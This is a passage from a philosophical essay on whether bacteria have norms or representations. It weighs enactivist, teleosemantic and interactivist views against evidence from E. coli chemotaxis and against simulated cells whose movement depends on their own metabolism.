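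That explanation competes with Di Paolo's account of norms. Bogotá points out that Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend a "radical" enactivism, can say, without appealing to sense-making, that selection has shaped organisms to target particular features of their surroundings. The two accounts have different implications for a living cell that chemists had assembled from scratch. If norms come from a history of selection, the cell has none, because it has no ancestors. Di Paolo's account, which derives norms from precarious self-production and adaptivity, implies that the cell has them as soon as it begins to regulate itself.

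### Are purposes only in the observer's description?

Philosophers who side with Maturana doubt that the cell has purposes or values in either case. Villalobos and Ward compare an organism's loop of sensing and moving to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. Observers stand in the part of the loop they call the environment, so they see the organism as directed toward the environment, much as a moving object counts as approaching only from some point of view.

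Villalobos and Ward also give the example of a candle, whose flame depends on oxygen but not on argon and in turn changes the gases around it. Nobody thinks the flame seeks oxygen or finds it valuable. They conclude that neither circular organisation nor selective interaction is enough for a system to have purposes, and they ask why the two together should be enough.

They direct this mainly at the route from circular organisation to a meaningful world, and deliberately leave adaptivity aside. Di Paolo can answer both examples better than Weber and Varela could. Whether a cell's store is approaching 2 does not depend on the observer's viewpoint. A flame that runs short of oxygen burns lower and goes out without doing anything to counter the shortage. The candle remains a difficulty for Weber and Varela because the flame also helps to sustain itself by melting and vaporising the wax it burns.

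A follower of Maturana can accept all this and still deny that sugar is good for the cell. On this view, the cell's chemistry responds differently to a falling store than to a rising one, and the observer adds the words "good" and "bad". Enactivists reply that the observer is not free to set the system's boundary anywhere. Di Paolo and Thompson hold that a living body makes itself distinct from its surroundings, and that this enables an observer to pick it out. In his reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Thompson concedes that what counts as the system depends on context and on the investigator's interests, and that an organism can always be described as controlled from outside. But he argues that such a description can obscure the patterns that come from the organism's own dynamics.

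This is a good reply on boundaries and tendencies. Once an investigator has picked out the cell, observation can settle the level of its store at which it fails and whether the store is rising or falling. The reply is weaker on value. Someone could know all of these facts and still decline to say that sugar is good for the cell, and it isn't obvious what mistake they would be making. A doctor who declined to say that insulin is good for a diabetic would seem to be missing something. That supports the enactivist a little, although the patient has wishes and feelings as well as a metabolism. The question about internal models is separate, because even if Maturana is right about values, a cell might still regulate itself relative to a limit that it has no record of.

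Enactivists who follow Jonas credit every organism with concern for its own existence. In *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016), Villalobos and Ward object that this is anthropomorphism, because it extends features of human experience to all living things, and that science cannot admit unexplained natural purposes. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, a commentary on their article, replies that enactivism does try to give its claims about purpose a rigorous scientific justification. Another commentary, *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, argues that the notion of anthropomorphism is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward's own position is open to the same charge.

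Bogotá distinguishes two things that enactivists mean by sense-making. The operational sense covers regulation as Di Paolo defined it, in which a bacterium responds differently to glucose and phenol according to how they affect it. The phenomenological sense adds a concerned point of view from which glucose matters. The charge of anthropomorphism applies only to this point of view. Bogotá nevertheless thinks that regulation alone is not enough to make a bacterium cognitive, and concludes that organisms must be subjects in the broadest sense. An experiment can show whether a bacterium behaves differently when its energy is falling, but it is hard to see how one could show that the bacterium has a point of view.

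## How E. coli finds food, and whether its memory is a representation

Biologists know fairly precisely what the swimming gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* responds to. It responds mostly to the sugars and amino acids outside it, though it also has a sensor for its own energy supply. It has a short-term memory too, and philosophers disagree about whether that memory represents anything.

### Runs, tumbles and the chain to the motor

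*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella, each with a motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments bundle together and push the cell along a fairly straight path, called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments fly apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a more or less random direction. Runs last about a second and tumbles about a tenth of a second, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. A 1972 track of a single cell, reproduced in Lecuit's *Cellular Motility*, shows 26 runs in 29.5 seconds.

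The cell can't aim at food. It can only change how soon it tumbles. If the concentration of an attractant rises during a run, tumbling becomes less likely, so runs in a good direction last longer than runs in a bad one, and the cell gradually drifts toward the food. Biologists call this chemotaxis. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bacterial aerotaxis*, describe the chain of events behind it:

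1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors, which are proteins that span the cell membrane.
2. The receptors change shape and make an attached enzyme, CheA, less active.
3. CheA normally puts phosphate groups on a small protein, CheY. Now it does so less often, while another enzyme keeps taking phosphate off.
4. CheY with phosphate makes the motors turn clockwise. As it becomes scarcer, the motors keep turning counterclockwise and the run continues.

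With only this chain, a cell in uniformly rich broth would hardly ever tumble, and a further rise in concentration could have little effect. A slower process prevents this. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again, and the enzyme CheB removes them. CheB works mainly on active receptors. When attractant makes the receptors less active, CheB removes methyl groups more slowly while CheR keeps adding them, so activity recovers.

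Biologists call this recovery adaptation, but it is different from Di Paolo's adaptivity. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) distinguish sensory adaptation, which keeps a receptor sensitive over a wide range of concentrations, from organismic adaptation, which keeps essential variables within viable limits. An organism could have organismic adaptation without sensory adaptation.

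### How tumbling returns to its baseline

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, reduced the slow process to one equation. Let $M$ be the amount of methylated receptor and $A$ the amount of active receptor, which determines how often the cell tumbles. In the simplest case, where only methylated receptors can be active,

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = V_R - V_B\,\frac{A}{K + A}$$

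Here $V_R$ is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups, which is constant because CheR always works at full capacity. The second term is the rate at which CheB removes them. It rises with $A$ toward a maximum of $V_B$, and $K$ is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. If $V_B$ is larger than $V_R$, the two rates balance at

$$A^* = \frac{K\,V_R}{V_B - V_R}$$

The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula, so tumbling returns to the same baseline at any constant concentration.

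Attractant changes $a$, the share of methylated receptors that are active, and therefore changes $A = aM$. Suppose that $V_R = 1$, $V_B = 3$ and $K = 10$, which gives a baseline of $A = 5$, and that adding attractant cuts $a$ from 0.5 to 0.25.

| Moment | $a$ | $M$ | $A$ | $dM/dt$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attractant | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Attractant just added | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | +0.4 |
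| After adaptation | 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Attractant just removed | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | −0.5 |

The surroundings are the same in the first and last rows, but receptor activity is twice as high in the last because the cell has just come from somewhere richer. That is how the cell compares the present with the past, without any part of it holding two numbers and subtracting one from the other.

Engineers call this integral feedback because $M$ is a running total (an integral) of methyl groups added minus those removed, and it keeps changing until addition and removal balance. If $M$ only rose in proportion to the drop in activity, activity could not fully recover, because the extra methyl groups would be gone by the time it reached baseline. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that Barkai and Leibler's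 model contains integral control. They argued that any system needs some form of integral control to return exactly to baseline despite variation in its parts, a conclusion related to the internal model principle of control theory. According to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, the same feedback makes the cell respond to the rate of change while smoothing out rapid noise.

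The return to baseline doesn't depend on finely tuned enzymes. When Barkai and Leibler randomly doubled or halved every parameter in a fuller model, more than 80 per cent of the altered versions still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. Alon, Surette and colleagues then changed the amounts of the proteins in living cells. Adaptation stayed precise, but the baseline and the time to reach it varied a good deal.

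This makes it hard to say that the cell stores a set point. No molecule stores the value 5, which results from the balance between two enzymes. Doubling $V_R$ moves the baseline from 5 to 20, and changing $V_B$ or $K$ would move it too. Barkai and Leibler do describe the activity as continuously compared with a reference value. Even if the baseline counts as a target, it is a target for receptor activity and doesn't specify how much sugar a cell needs.

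### Adler's evidence that the cell follows a proxy

None of this settles whether the cell detects food itself or the benefit it gets from food. In the 1950s, Rod Clayton's experiments on a photosynthetic bacterium suggested a link between chemotaxis and metabolic need. But *Twists and turns*, a retrospective on forty years of research, recounts that the idea lost support in the late 1960s. The biochemist Julius Adler played a large part in that decline.

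Lecuit also reproduces the opening pages of Adler's 1969 paper, *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria*. At the time, many biologists thought bacteria sensed the energy they got from an attractant. To test this, Adler pushed a thin glass tube filled with a chemical into a drop of swimming *E. coli*, waited an hour, and counted the bacteria inside the tube.

Some nutrients did not attract the bacteria. The cells could grow on glycerol, for example, but did not gather in a tube of it. The comparison between serine and pyruvate is more informative, because *E. coli* converts much of its serine into pyruvate. About 194,000 bacteria entered a tube of serine, but pyruvate did not attract them, although the same cells oxidised it readily. If they had been following the products of digestion, or the energy from it, pyruvate should have attracted them too.

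Adler then tried attractants that the cells couldn't use. One mutant strain had defects in all three enzymes it needed to metabolise galactose, and another lacked the genes for them. He grew both strains on a different sugar, mannose, so they had energy to swim, and both swam strongly toward galactose. Adler concluded that metabolising a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for being attracted to it, and that the receptors detect the chemical itself.

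Egbert and colleagues report that Igor Zhulin and collaborators did observe *E. coli* swimming toward glycerol, at concentrations similar to Adler's. This weakens the evidence that some nutrients fail to attract the bacteria, but the galactose mutants still show that a cell can pursue a sugar that gives it no benefit.

In this behaviour, sugar is a proxy for energy, and evolution fixed the proxy. In the environments where *E. coli* evolved, cells that swam toward galactose presumably got more to eat. A receptor on the outside of the cell also lets it respond before it has digested anything. But if the link between sugar and energy breaks, as it does in the mutants, the cell keeps following the sugar.

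This supports the worry that the bacterium in Di Paolo's example might just be built to follow sugar. Di Paolo could reply that when sugar rises around a normal cell, the cell is usually also moving away from the viability boundary. But the cell's present viability doesn't affect how it steers, so the galactose mutant would behave the same way if it were starving.

### Energy taxis

Adler's conclusion doesn't cover energy taxis, in which *E. coli*'s movement depends on changes in its own energy supply. The clearest example is its response to oxygen.

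Cells get much of their energy by passing electrons along a chain of molecules in the membrane to oxygen. This creates a difference in charge and acidity across the membrane, called the proton motive force, which drives the flagellar motors. Huang and colleagues explain that *E. coli* has two receptors that respond to this process without detecting oxygen itself. One, Aer, carries a molecule that gains or loses electrons depending on the state of the chain. The other, the serine receptor Tsr, also responds to the proton motive force, and a larger jump in that force makes the cell swim smoothly for longer. Both receptors act on the motors through CheA and CheY.

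*Aer is a bidirectional redox sensor mediating negative chemotaxis to antibiotic-induced ROS* (Bhattarai, Moore and colleagues, 2026) supports a model in which the molecule carried by the receptor Aer is normally halfway between its oxidised form (fewest electrons) and its reduced form (most electrons), and a shift in either direction makes the cell tumble more. When the researchers added hydrogen peroxide, which removes electrons, the motors went from about 39 reversals a minute to about 65. Cells without Aer did not show this avoidance. So a single receptor can keep a cell away from two opposite dangers without a separate record of a target between them, though nobody has yet directly observed the fully reduced form of Aer.

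Other species rely on metabolism more heavily. Poole, Smith and Armitage, in *Chemotactic signalling in Rhodobacter sphaeroides requires metabolism of attractants*, found that this bacterium swims toward the amino acid alanine but not toward a close analogue that it takes in by the same route yet can't metabolise. This is the reverse of Adler's result with galactose. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium, blocking the metabolism of one attractant abolishes the response to that attractant alone, and supplying another food the cells can metabolise stops them from pursuing any of the attractants studied. Egbert and colleagues, who also built a simulated cell that steers by its metabolism alone, conclude from such findings that metabolism-dependent chemotaxis may be more common than biologists had assumed.

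Energy taxis is a much better example for Di Paolo than sugar-seeking. The signal comes from inside the cell, it concerns something the cell needs to stay alive, and changes in it affect where the cell goes. But the state of Aer is not the same as the cell's prospects. When Bhattarai and colleagues gave *E. coli* the antibiotic kanamycin, the motors at first turned as they do for an attractant, and the response changed to avoidance only after about six minutes. Cells without Aer showed neither phase. The early phase may occur because kanamycin disrupts the proton motive force as it enters. If so, an internal signal can mislead a cell just as an external one can.

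### Is the methylation level a representation?

Biologists often describe adaptation in terms of memory. *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli*, for instance, states that adaptation often represents the cell's "memory" of earlier conditions, and that a cell that adapts fast soon "forgets" a stimulus. This usage doesn't settle whether the methylation level is a representation in the strict sense.

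The methylation level $M$ varies with the attractant concentration it might represent. In the worked example, it settles at 10 without attractant and 20 with it. Unlike a thermostat's sensor, it also guides behaviour in place of something absent, since the concentration of a few seconds ago can no longer act on the cell. A harder condition to meet is that a representation can be wrong. Suppose a chance burst of CheR activity raises $M$ from 10 to 20 while the surroundings stay the same. Receptor activity doubles, and the cell tumbles as if it had just left a richer place.

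Is anything in this over-methylated cell false, or has its chemistry merely fluctuated? The same doubt arises about the galactose mutant swimming toward useless sugar, and about the cell whose motors respond to kanamycin as if to an attractant. (The kanamycin response depends on Aer, which lacks the usual methylation sites, so the methylation level is not the only candidate for a representation.)

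Teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from biological function, gives the most straightforward argument that the memory is a representation. The family includes the theories of Dretske and the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On this view, the methylation system exists today because tracking recent conditions helped earlier bacteria climb gradients, so its function is to match those conditions. In the over-methylated cell it fails to match them, which means the cell has a false memory, though a very modest one.

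Theories in this family disagree about the galactose mutant. If the receptor's function is to indicate galactose, it is working correctly, and the only problem is that galactose is no longer useful to the mutant. Millikan looks instead at the parts that use a signal, and at the conditions they need to do what selection favoured them for. Longer runs helped ancestral cells when they led to food, so on her approach the mutant's signal is about food, and it is false. She could say much the same about kanamycin.

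Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, discuss a simple kind of representation that Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu", which both describes a situation and prescribes an action. The CheY signal fits this better than methylation does. A lot of phosphorylated CheY means roughly "getting worse, so turn". A methylation level of 20 goes with ordinary swimming in one row of the table and frequent tumbling in another, so by itself it doesn't prescribe an action. It is more like a record that the cell uses together with a present reading. The record is also somewhat vague, because Tsr responds to acidity and temperature as well as to serine, so the same level on that receptor could have several causes.

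Mark Bickhard rejects the idea of a record. In his theory, interactivism, no internal state represents something merely by corresponding to it or standing in for it. Representation begins when an agent has some internal indication of what it could do next, because such an indication can be true or false. It is false, for example, when a person in a forest sets out to fetch a beer from the fridge, since that action isn't available. In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) contrasts a candle flame, which can do nothing when the wax runs low, with a bacterium, which can switch between swimming and tumbling to keep itself going.

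So for Bickhard the methylation level is not a representation, though it contributes to a process that may be one. The error is in the anticipation. The galactose mutant keeps swimming as if that would help to maintain it, but swimming doesn't help. Bickhard introduces representation for agents that have to select among possible interactions, and a bacterium that can only run or tumble is probably a borderline case. Unlike teleosemantics, his theory defines a function as a contribution to keeping the system going now, whatever its history, so even a cell without ancestors could be in error.

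Radical enactivists deny that the cell's memory is a representation. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that the methylation level covaries with recent concentrations, and that selection explains why the cell responds to it. But they deny that covariation amounts to content. The number of rings in a tree covaries with its age, but the rings can't be true or false. On their view, an organism can be directed at something without representing it, and content requires public symbols and shared practices for using them correctly. They would say that the galactose mutant misses the food that selection shaped its kind to pursue, but doesn't misrepresent it. Similarly, the over-methylated cell responds badly but has no false memory, because nothing in it described the past.

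Schlicht and Starzak think this sets the standard for content too high. They borrow an example from the psychologist Stephen Palmer: a log looks fit to sit on but is too rotten to bear a person's weight. Seeing the log that way can be inaccurate, and Hutto and Myin themselves say that anything with specified conditions of satisfaction has content. The argument is strong for human perception but harder to apply to a bacterium. The sugar may not seem any particular way to the bacterium, in which case calling its response "inaccurate" may only mean that the response was unsuccessful.

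Schlicht and Starzak take an opposing worry from William Ramsey. If a representation is whatever an input activates and later processing uses, nearly any mechanism has representations, and the word explains very little. Barkai and Leibler's equation, for example, predicts when a cell will tumble without mentioning representation. To explain why cells have the mechanism, a biologist has to mention that $M$ tracks past concentrations, but Hutto and Myin can accept that too. The remaining disagreement is over whether a state is about something just because it was selected to track it.

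### Is monitoring already a kind of representing?

Autopoietic enactivists, such as Thompson and Di Paolo, can treat methylation as one of the processes by which the cell regulates its encounters. For them, a response is an error if it moves the cell toward its viability boundary or fails to counter such a movement. The galactose mutant therefore makes an error if it spends its energy pursuing a sugar it can't use while it starves, and a cell that kept swimming into a lethal dose of kanamycin would make a serious one.

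Bickhard argues that the activities enactivists call sense-making are already representational. These activities depend on the organism's past, and that dependence could be in error. It therefore has a truth value, and anything with a truth value is representational. He makes this argument about sense-making between people "or other organisms", and it seems to fit *E. coli* well, since the bacterium could not climb a gradient without depending on its past. The same objection applies to Thompson's use of the word "monitor" in his account of adaptivity.

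The argument is incomplete as it stands, because a footprint also depends on the past and is not true or false. But the cell uses its methylation level, while nothing uses a footprint unless a tracker comes along. The argument is stronger if it includes that use.

Enactivists can answer that a response may fail without anything being false, as when a heart skips a beat. This works for many failures, but it is incomplete. Suppose the over-methylated cell tumbles and happens to point toward a rich patch of sugar. Judged by its viability, the cell has done well, yet something did go wrong in it. On the teleosemantic description, its memory was inaccurate and it was lucky. An enactivist can call the burst of CheR activity a malfunction, but it is hard to explain why it counts as one without saying that the methylation level no longer matched the recent past, which comes close to conceding that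 the level has something to match.

Even if the methylation level counts as a representation, it represents the cell's recent surroundings, not what is good for the cell. A bacterium with the same receptors and methylation system, but with motors that turned the opposite way in response to CheY, would have the same memory and swim away from its food. Whether a cell seeks or avoids sugar depends on how the signal drives the motor, and nothing in the memory records which of the two keeps the cell alive.

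## A simulated cell steered by its own metabolism

The mutant *E. coli* swam toward galactose they couldn't digest because their receptors detect the sugar, not its benefit. A cell whose movements depended directly on its metabolism should avoid that mistake. Egbert, Di Paolo and a colleague simulated such a cell, so their model is a natural place to look for the kind of regulation Di Paolo describes.

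### Steering without a sensor

The simulated cell takes in a material resource $M$ and an energy resource $E$. A catalyst $C$ turns them into more catalyst and a low-energy waste product $W$:

$$M + E + C \rightarrow 2C + W$$

This reaction stands for a whole metabolic network. The catalyst also breaks down over time, so a cell that goes too long without resources loses its metabolism altogether.

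The cell has no receptors and no chain of signals like the one from CheA to CheY. At each step it either runs or tumbles, and a tumbling cell stays where it is. The probability of a tumble is proportional to the amount of catalyst. A cell with plenty of catalyst therefore tumbles so often that it hardly moves, while a cell with little wanders until it reaches a place where it can make enough. Biologists have seen this pattern in *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, and in *E. coli* after disabling its usual signalling pathway. In normal *E. coli*, by contrast, improving conditions reduce tumbling.

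The modellers spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square containing one patch of food, and the cells gathered around the patch. They no longer gathered when a second food was available everywhere at half the peak concentration of the first, because they could make enough catalyst where they were. In another run, two foods lay in different corners and cells collected at both. Halfway through, the modellers added a substance that made one food useless, and the cells left that corner and stayed in the other. The cells also moved away from high concentrations of a metabolic poison. *Azospirillum brasilense* responds in similar ways to alternative foods and blocked metabolism.

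Two further experiments involved effects that biologists might look for. In one, cells couldn't use a food until they had picked up another chemical, which was available only in a strip on the far side of the square. The food didn't affect where they stopped until they had wandered through the strip, after which they gathered around the food. In the other, the two resources increased in directions at right angles to each other, and there was a patch of poison. The cells collected where the combination let their metabolism run well, rather than where either resource was most concentrated. Such a cell doesn't need to weigh benefits against harms, because its catalyst level already reflects their combined effect.

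Egbert, in *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour*, sums up this sort of strategy as a rule to keep doing the same thing while healthy. The strategy has an advantage over a dedicated receptor when a cell meets something new. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo argue in *Behavioral metabolution* that the link between metabolism and behaviour can let a cell immediately evaluate an unfamiliar compound, such as one that activates a new metabolic pathway. A receptor for that compound would first have to evolve.

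The catalyst level is hard to see as a representation, because it is part of the metabolism rather than a measurement of it and can't misrepresent itself. Neither natural selection nor the modellers gave the catalyst the function of indicating food, so Dretske's test gives little reason to say that it misrepresents anything. This applies even if all the food vanished and the cell kept tumbling on the spot until its catalyst ran down, although one could call that a mistake about the surroundings.

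The model falls short of Di Paolo's definition in one respect, however, because the probability of tumbling depends on how much catalyst there is, not on whether the amount is rising or falling. The modellers also acknowledge that the cell could find food without autocatalysis, in which the catalyst helps to make more of itself. A simpler reaction would produce much of the same behaviour. So the simulation shows that a cell can steer by its internal state without a sensor, but self-production contributes less to this than an enactivist might hope.

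### Cells that respond to food, to themselves, or to both

Steering by metabolism has disadvantages too. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared it with steering by food in a simpler model with two quantities. One is the food level $F$. The other, $A$, is the amount of metabolites, which lumps together all the chemicals in the cell's metabolic network. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, use for a metabolism of this form,

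$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 0.5\,F A^2 - 0.075\,A^3 - A$$

The first term is the production of new metabolites from food, which speeds up as the metabolism grows. The second is the reverse reaction, and the third is breakdown.

The same food level can be enough for one cell and too little for another. At a food level of 1.12, a cell with $A = 4$ grows by 0.16 per unit of time, but a cell with $A = 2$ shrinks by 0.36 and will die if nothing changes.

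Egbert added a second way to die: a cell with too many metabolites bursts. Otherwise a cell could do perfectly well by growing as fast as possible. (Egbert concedes that death by overfeeding may be rare or absent in modern bacteria.) Each cell can raise or lower its food level at a limited rate, for example by swimming, and follows one of four rules:

1. Food only: move toward a food level of 1.12.
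2. Metabolite level only: seek more food when $A$ is below 4, and less when it is above 4.
3. Change in metabolites only: seek more food when $A$ is falling, and less when it is rising.
4. Both: follow a version of the third rule when $A$ is low, and a version of the first when $A$ is high.

The food-only cell can move to a food level where it dies when its metabolism is small. Suppose it has $A = 2$ at a food level of 1.4. It is growing by 0.2 per unit of time, but its rule takes it down to 1.12, where it shrinks and dies. If it had stayed at 1.4 until $A$ passed about 3, it could have moved to 1.12 safely. Other hungry cells with this rule move in the right direction but too slowly.

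The cell that responds only to its metabolite level survives some of these cases, but it can overshoot. With a small metabolism and plenty of food, it keeps seeking more until $A$ gets close to 4. By then there is too much food for it to reduce in time, and the cell bursts. This cell survived fewer starting conditions than the food-only cell. Egbert warns that different constants might reverse this result, but thinks that each rule would still fail in some cases, because each ignores something that affects growth.

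The third rule did better than the other two, even though it uses only an internal signal. That signal is the rate at which $A$ changes, which carries information about the food as well as $A$ because it depends on both. This rule comes closest to Di Paolo's definition, because it responds to the direction of change. But it opposes recovery as well as decline. A starving cell that starts to grow will reduce its food until the growth stops, and it may settle at an unstable equilibrium close to death, where a small disturbance could kill it. Because the cell can die in two ways, the direction of change alone doesn't determine whether a change is good for it.

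The switching cell avoids this problem. While its metabolism is small, its target growth rate is about 0.29 instead of zero, so it finds enough food to grow. As $A$ increases, the food rule gradually takes over and brings the cell down to a food level of about 1.1. This is roughly what the food-only cell with $A = 2$ needed to do. The switching cell survived more starting conditions than any of the others.

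Egbert also placed the four kinds of cells along a food gradient, where they moved in different patterns. For instance, cells that followed their metabolite level swung back and forth past their target, while hungry switching cells climbed the gradient and then came partway back. Biologists could starve or overfeed real bacteria and look for such patterns, which would give some evidence of what the bacteria respond to.

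All four rules contain target values, which makes these cells look more like thermostats than the 2010 cell did. A target in an equation need not correspond to a value stored in a cell, but Egbert's model doesn't specify the chemistry behind the rules, so it can't show that a cell could follow them without storing their targets.

### Viable and precarious states

Bursting is a limit that Egbert imposed. Barandiaran and Egbert leave it out and ask what limits follow from the metabolism itself. At a fixed food level, the amount of metabolites holds steady when $A = 0$, which is death, or when

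$$0.075A^2 - 0.5FA + 1 = 0$$

This equation has no real solution if $F$ is below about 1.095, so every cell will die if the food stays that scarce. At $F = 1.4$ there are two solutions, about 1.76 and 7.57. A cell that starts above 1.76 settles at 7.57, while one that starts below 1.76 declines to zero.

The living states therefore fall into different regions:

- In the viable region, the cell will survive if the food level stays as it is.
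- In the precarious region, the cell will die if the food level stays as it is, but enough additional food would save it.
- In the terminal region, the cell is still alive, but the food level can't rise fast enough to save it. In a real cell, the membrane might limit how quickly food can enter.

("Precarious" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in enactivism, where it would apply to cells in the viable region too.)

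The limit of 1.76 follows from the model's reactions, although the modellers chose the constants so that the metabolism would have a living and a dead stable state. It is therefore more plausible that this limit belongs to the cell than that the angle at which Ashby set his relay belongs to his machine. A cell can also cross this boundary and come back, so it can fail without dying.

### The normative field

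Barandiaran and Egbert then measure how far a precarious cell is from safety. For each precarious state, their normative field gives the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell into the viable region in time.

Two cells at a food level of 1.0, one with $A = 4$ and the other with $A = 2$, will both die if the food stays at that level. If the food level rises by 0.1 per unit of time, the first cell shrinks to about 3.7 and then starts to grow, while the second keeps shrinking and dies. Solving the equation numerically shows that the smallest increase that would save the second cell is between 0.2 and 0.25 per unit of time, so it is worse off than the first by a definite amount.

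No part of the cell has to contain these numbers. Barandiaran and Egbert call norms "virtual" because they depend on what would happen to the cell under other conditions, and its present state doesn't specify them. So some conditions can be better for a cell's survival than others even if the cell has no internal model of what is good for it. Barandiaran and Egbert also say that norms have no causal effect. The field therefore can't explain why a cell moves as it does. An explanation requires some mechanism that happens to respond in the right way.

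### Testing whether a cell follows its norms

Barandiaran and Egbert count behaviour as norm-following if its effect correlates positively with the normative field. Suppose the cell with $A = 2$ needs its food level to rise by 0.25 per unit of time. If swimming raises the level by 0.3, the cell follows the norm and survives. If swimming raises it by only 0.1, the cell still follows the norm, but not strongly enough, and dies. If it swims away from food, it goes against the norm. If its movements make no difference to the food level, the correlation is zero, and the cell also dies.

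The word "correlation" can mislead here. Suppose two simulated cells each start from three different precarious states:

| Increase needed | Increase achieved by cell 1 | Increase achieved by cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The ordinary correlation coefficient is +1 for cell 1, which dies every time, and −1 for cell 2, which survives every time. Barandiaran and Egbert probably don't mean this coefficient, since they describe behaviour that matches the direction of the field but not its length. On that reading, both cells follow the norm.

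The test can separate acting appropriately from surviving. Barandiaran and Egbert released three simulated cells at different distances from a food source. Each compared the current food level with the level a moment earlier, with some random error, and tumbled if the level seemed to have fallen. One cell drifted slightly away from the food, then turned and moved toward it, but too late to survive. Another survived despite moving away from the food at one point and briefly leaving the viable region at another.

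To remove this randomness, they also simulated a cell that always swims straight toward the food. With their settings, its food level changes according to

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = 0.2\,F \ln\frac{2}{F}$$

At $F = 1.0$ this is about 0.14, and it never exceeds 0.15. That is enough to save the cell with $A = 4$ but not the one with $A = 2$, even though both swim in the best possible direction. Barandiaran and Egbert divide the cell's precarious states into an adaptive region, where behaviour can save the cell, and a futile region, where it can't. The boundary between the two depends on the cell's metabolism, but also on how fast it swims and where the food is.

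These swimming cells, however, respond to food and not to their metabolism. This works because the model leaves out bursting, so more food is always better. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that such a system can follow a norm "blindly", and suggest making movement depend on $A$, or on $A$ and $F$ together. They also concede that a single autocatalytic reaction may not be enough to make the cell a biological individual. The model explains well where a cell's limits come from, but its cells steer by a proxy, much as *E. coli* does when it follows sugar.

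### Links that the modellers wrote by hand

In each of the three models, the modellers wrote the rule linking the cell's condition or surroundings to its movement. If they had made tumbling in the 2010 cell more likely when catalyst was scarce, the same metabolism would have kept the cell in places where it starved and sent it away from food. Self-production does not rule this out. They also set the energy values behind the reaction rates by hand, partly so that the model would show the behaviour that interested them.

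Egbert chose the numbers in the 2013 rules more systematically. For the first three rules, a program sampled many combinations and picked the best. For the switching rule, he used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly compares candidate solutions, makes the worse ones more like the better ones and adds small random changes. The score combined the share of starting conditions that a cell survived with its average distance from both kinds of death. The program that selected the cells therefore used a description of what is good for them, although the cells themselves contain none. Natural selection shapes real bacteria in a similar way, but without calculating a score.

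A defender could reply that a real cell might acquire such a link easily. Egbert and colleagues raise the possibility that fumarate, a normal product of metabolism, plays this role in bacteria. In later work on the origins of life, Egbert and co-authors argue that behaviour based on a system's own viability is simple enough to have come before Darwinian evolution. If one metabolic product happened to slow a primitive cell down, the cell would tend to linger wherever its metabolism ran well. This makes the 2010 rule less artificial, but the cell would still have acquired the link by luck and not as a consequence of self-production.

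### Are survival limits norms or only facts?

In *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo object to calling any of this normative. They argue that enactivists confuse norms with dispositions. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, but nobody thinks it ought to. They contrast this with Manolo, a heavy smoker who is disposed to light every cigarette he sees. When a doctor warns him about his lungs, he stops, although he still feels the urge. A norm can hold back a disposition in this way, but a bacterium has only its dispositions, and nobody can correct it. The three critics aren't proposing that the cell needs an internal model, since they share the enactivists' opposition to representations.

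They also argue that if a cell merely acts on its dispositions, one can't separate a failure of its behaviour from the effects of a hostile environment. But an observer can separate them by calculation, using the normative field. The cell with $A = 2$ that swims straight toward food dies because it can't get there fast enough. If the cell with $A = 4$ swam away from food and died, its behaviour would be to blame, since swimming the other way would have saved it. The observer can also pick out living cells that are moving in the wrong direction, if "wrong" means only "contrary to what survival requires".

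Heras-Escribano and colleagues use a stricter meaning, from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 1004 after 1000. When told that this is a mistake, he insists that he is going on in the same way, because he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000", and so on. His reading fits every example he has seen. If acting correctly only meant following one's own interpretation, he could never be wrong, and the rule would exclude nothing. Following a rule therefore requires a difference between what seems right to him and what is right.

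*Enactivism, action and normativity* (2015), a later paper by the same three authors, applies this to sense-making. If each organism's own response settles what its surroundings mean to it, they argue, the organism cannot get that meaning wrong. A rule-follower must also be able to realise that it has made a mistake, so it is not enough for someone else to see the error. They think creatures acquire this ability by learning shared practices. They accept that a person can follow some rules alone, as when Robinson Crusoe names the trees on his island and uses the names consistently. But others could in principle learn his names, and he learned what a mistake is from other people.

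The part of this argument about room for error works better against the enactivists' vocabulary than against the model. In the model, the metabolism and the food supply determine what is good for a cell, not the cell's response, so the cell can respond badly. The noisy food-seeking cell has something like a gap between how things seem and how they are, because random error can make it keep swimming while its food level is falling. But it can't detect the error, and a later measurement only sends it in a new direction. By Wittgenstein's standard it is not following a rule, and a more elaborate normative field wouldn't change that.

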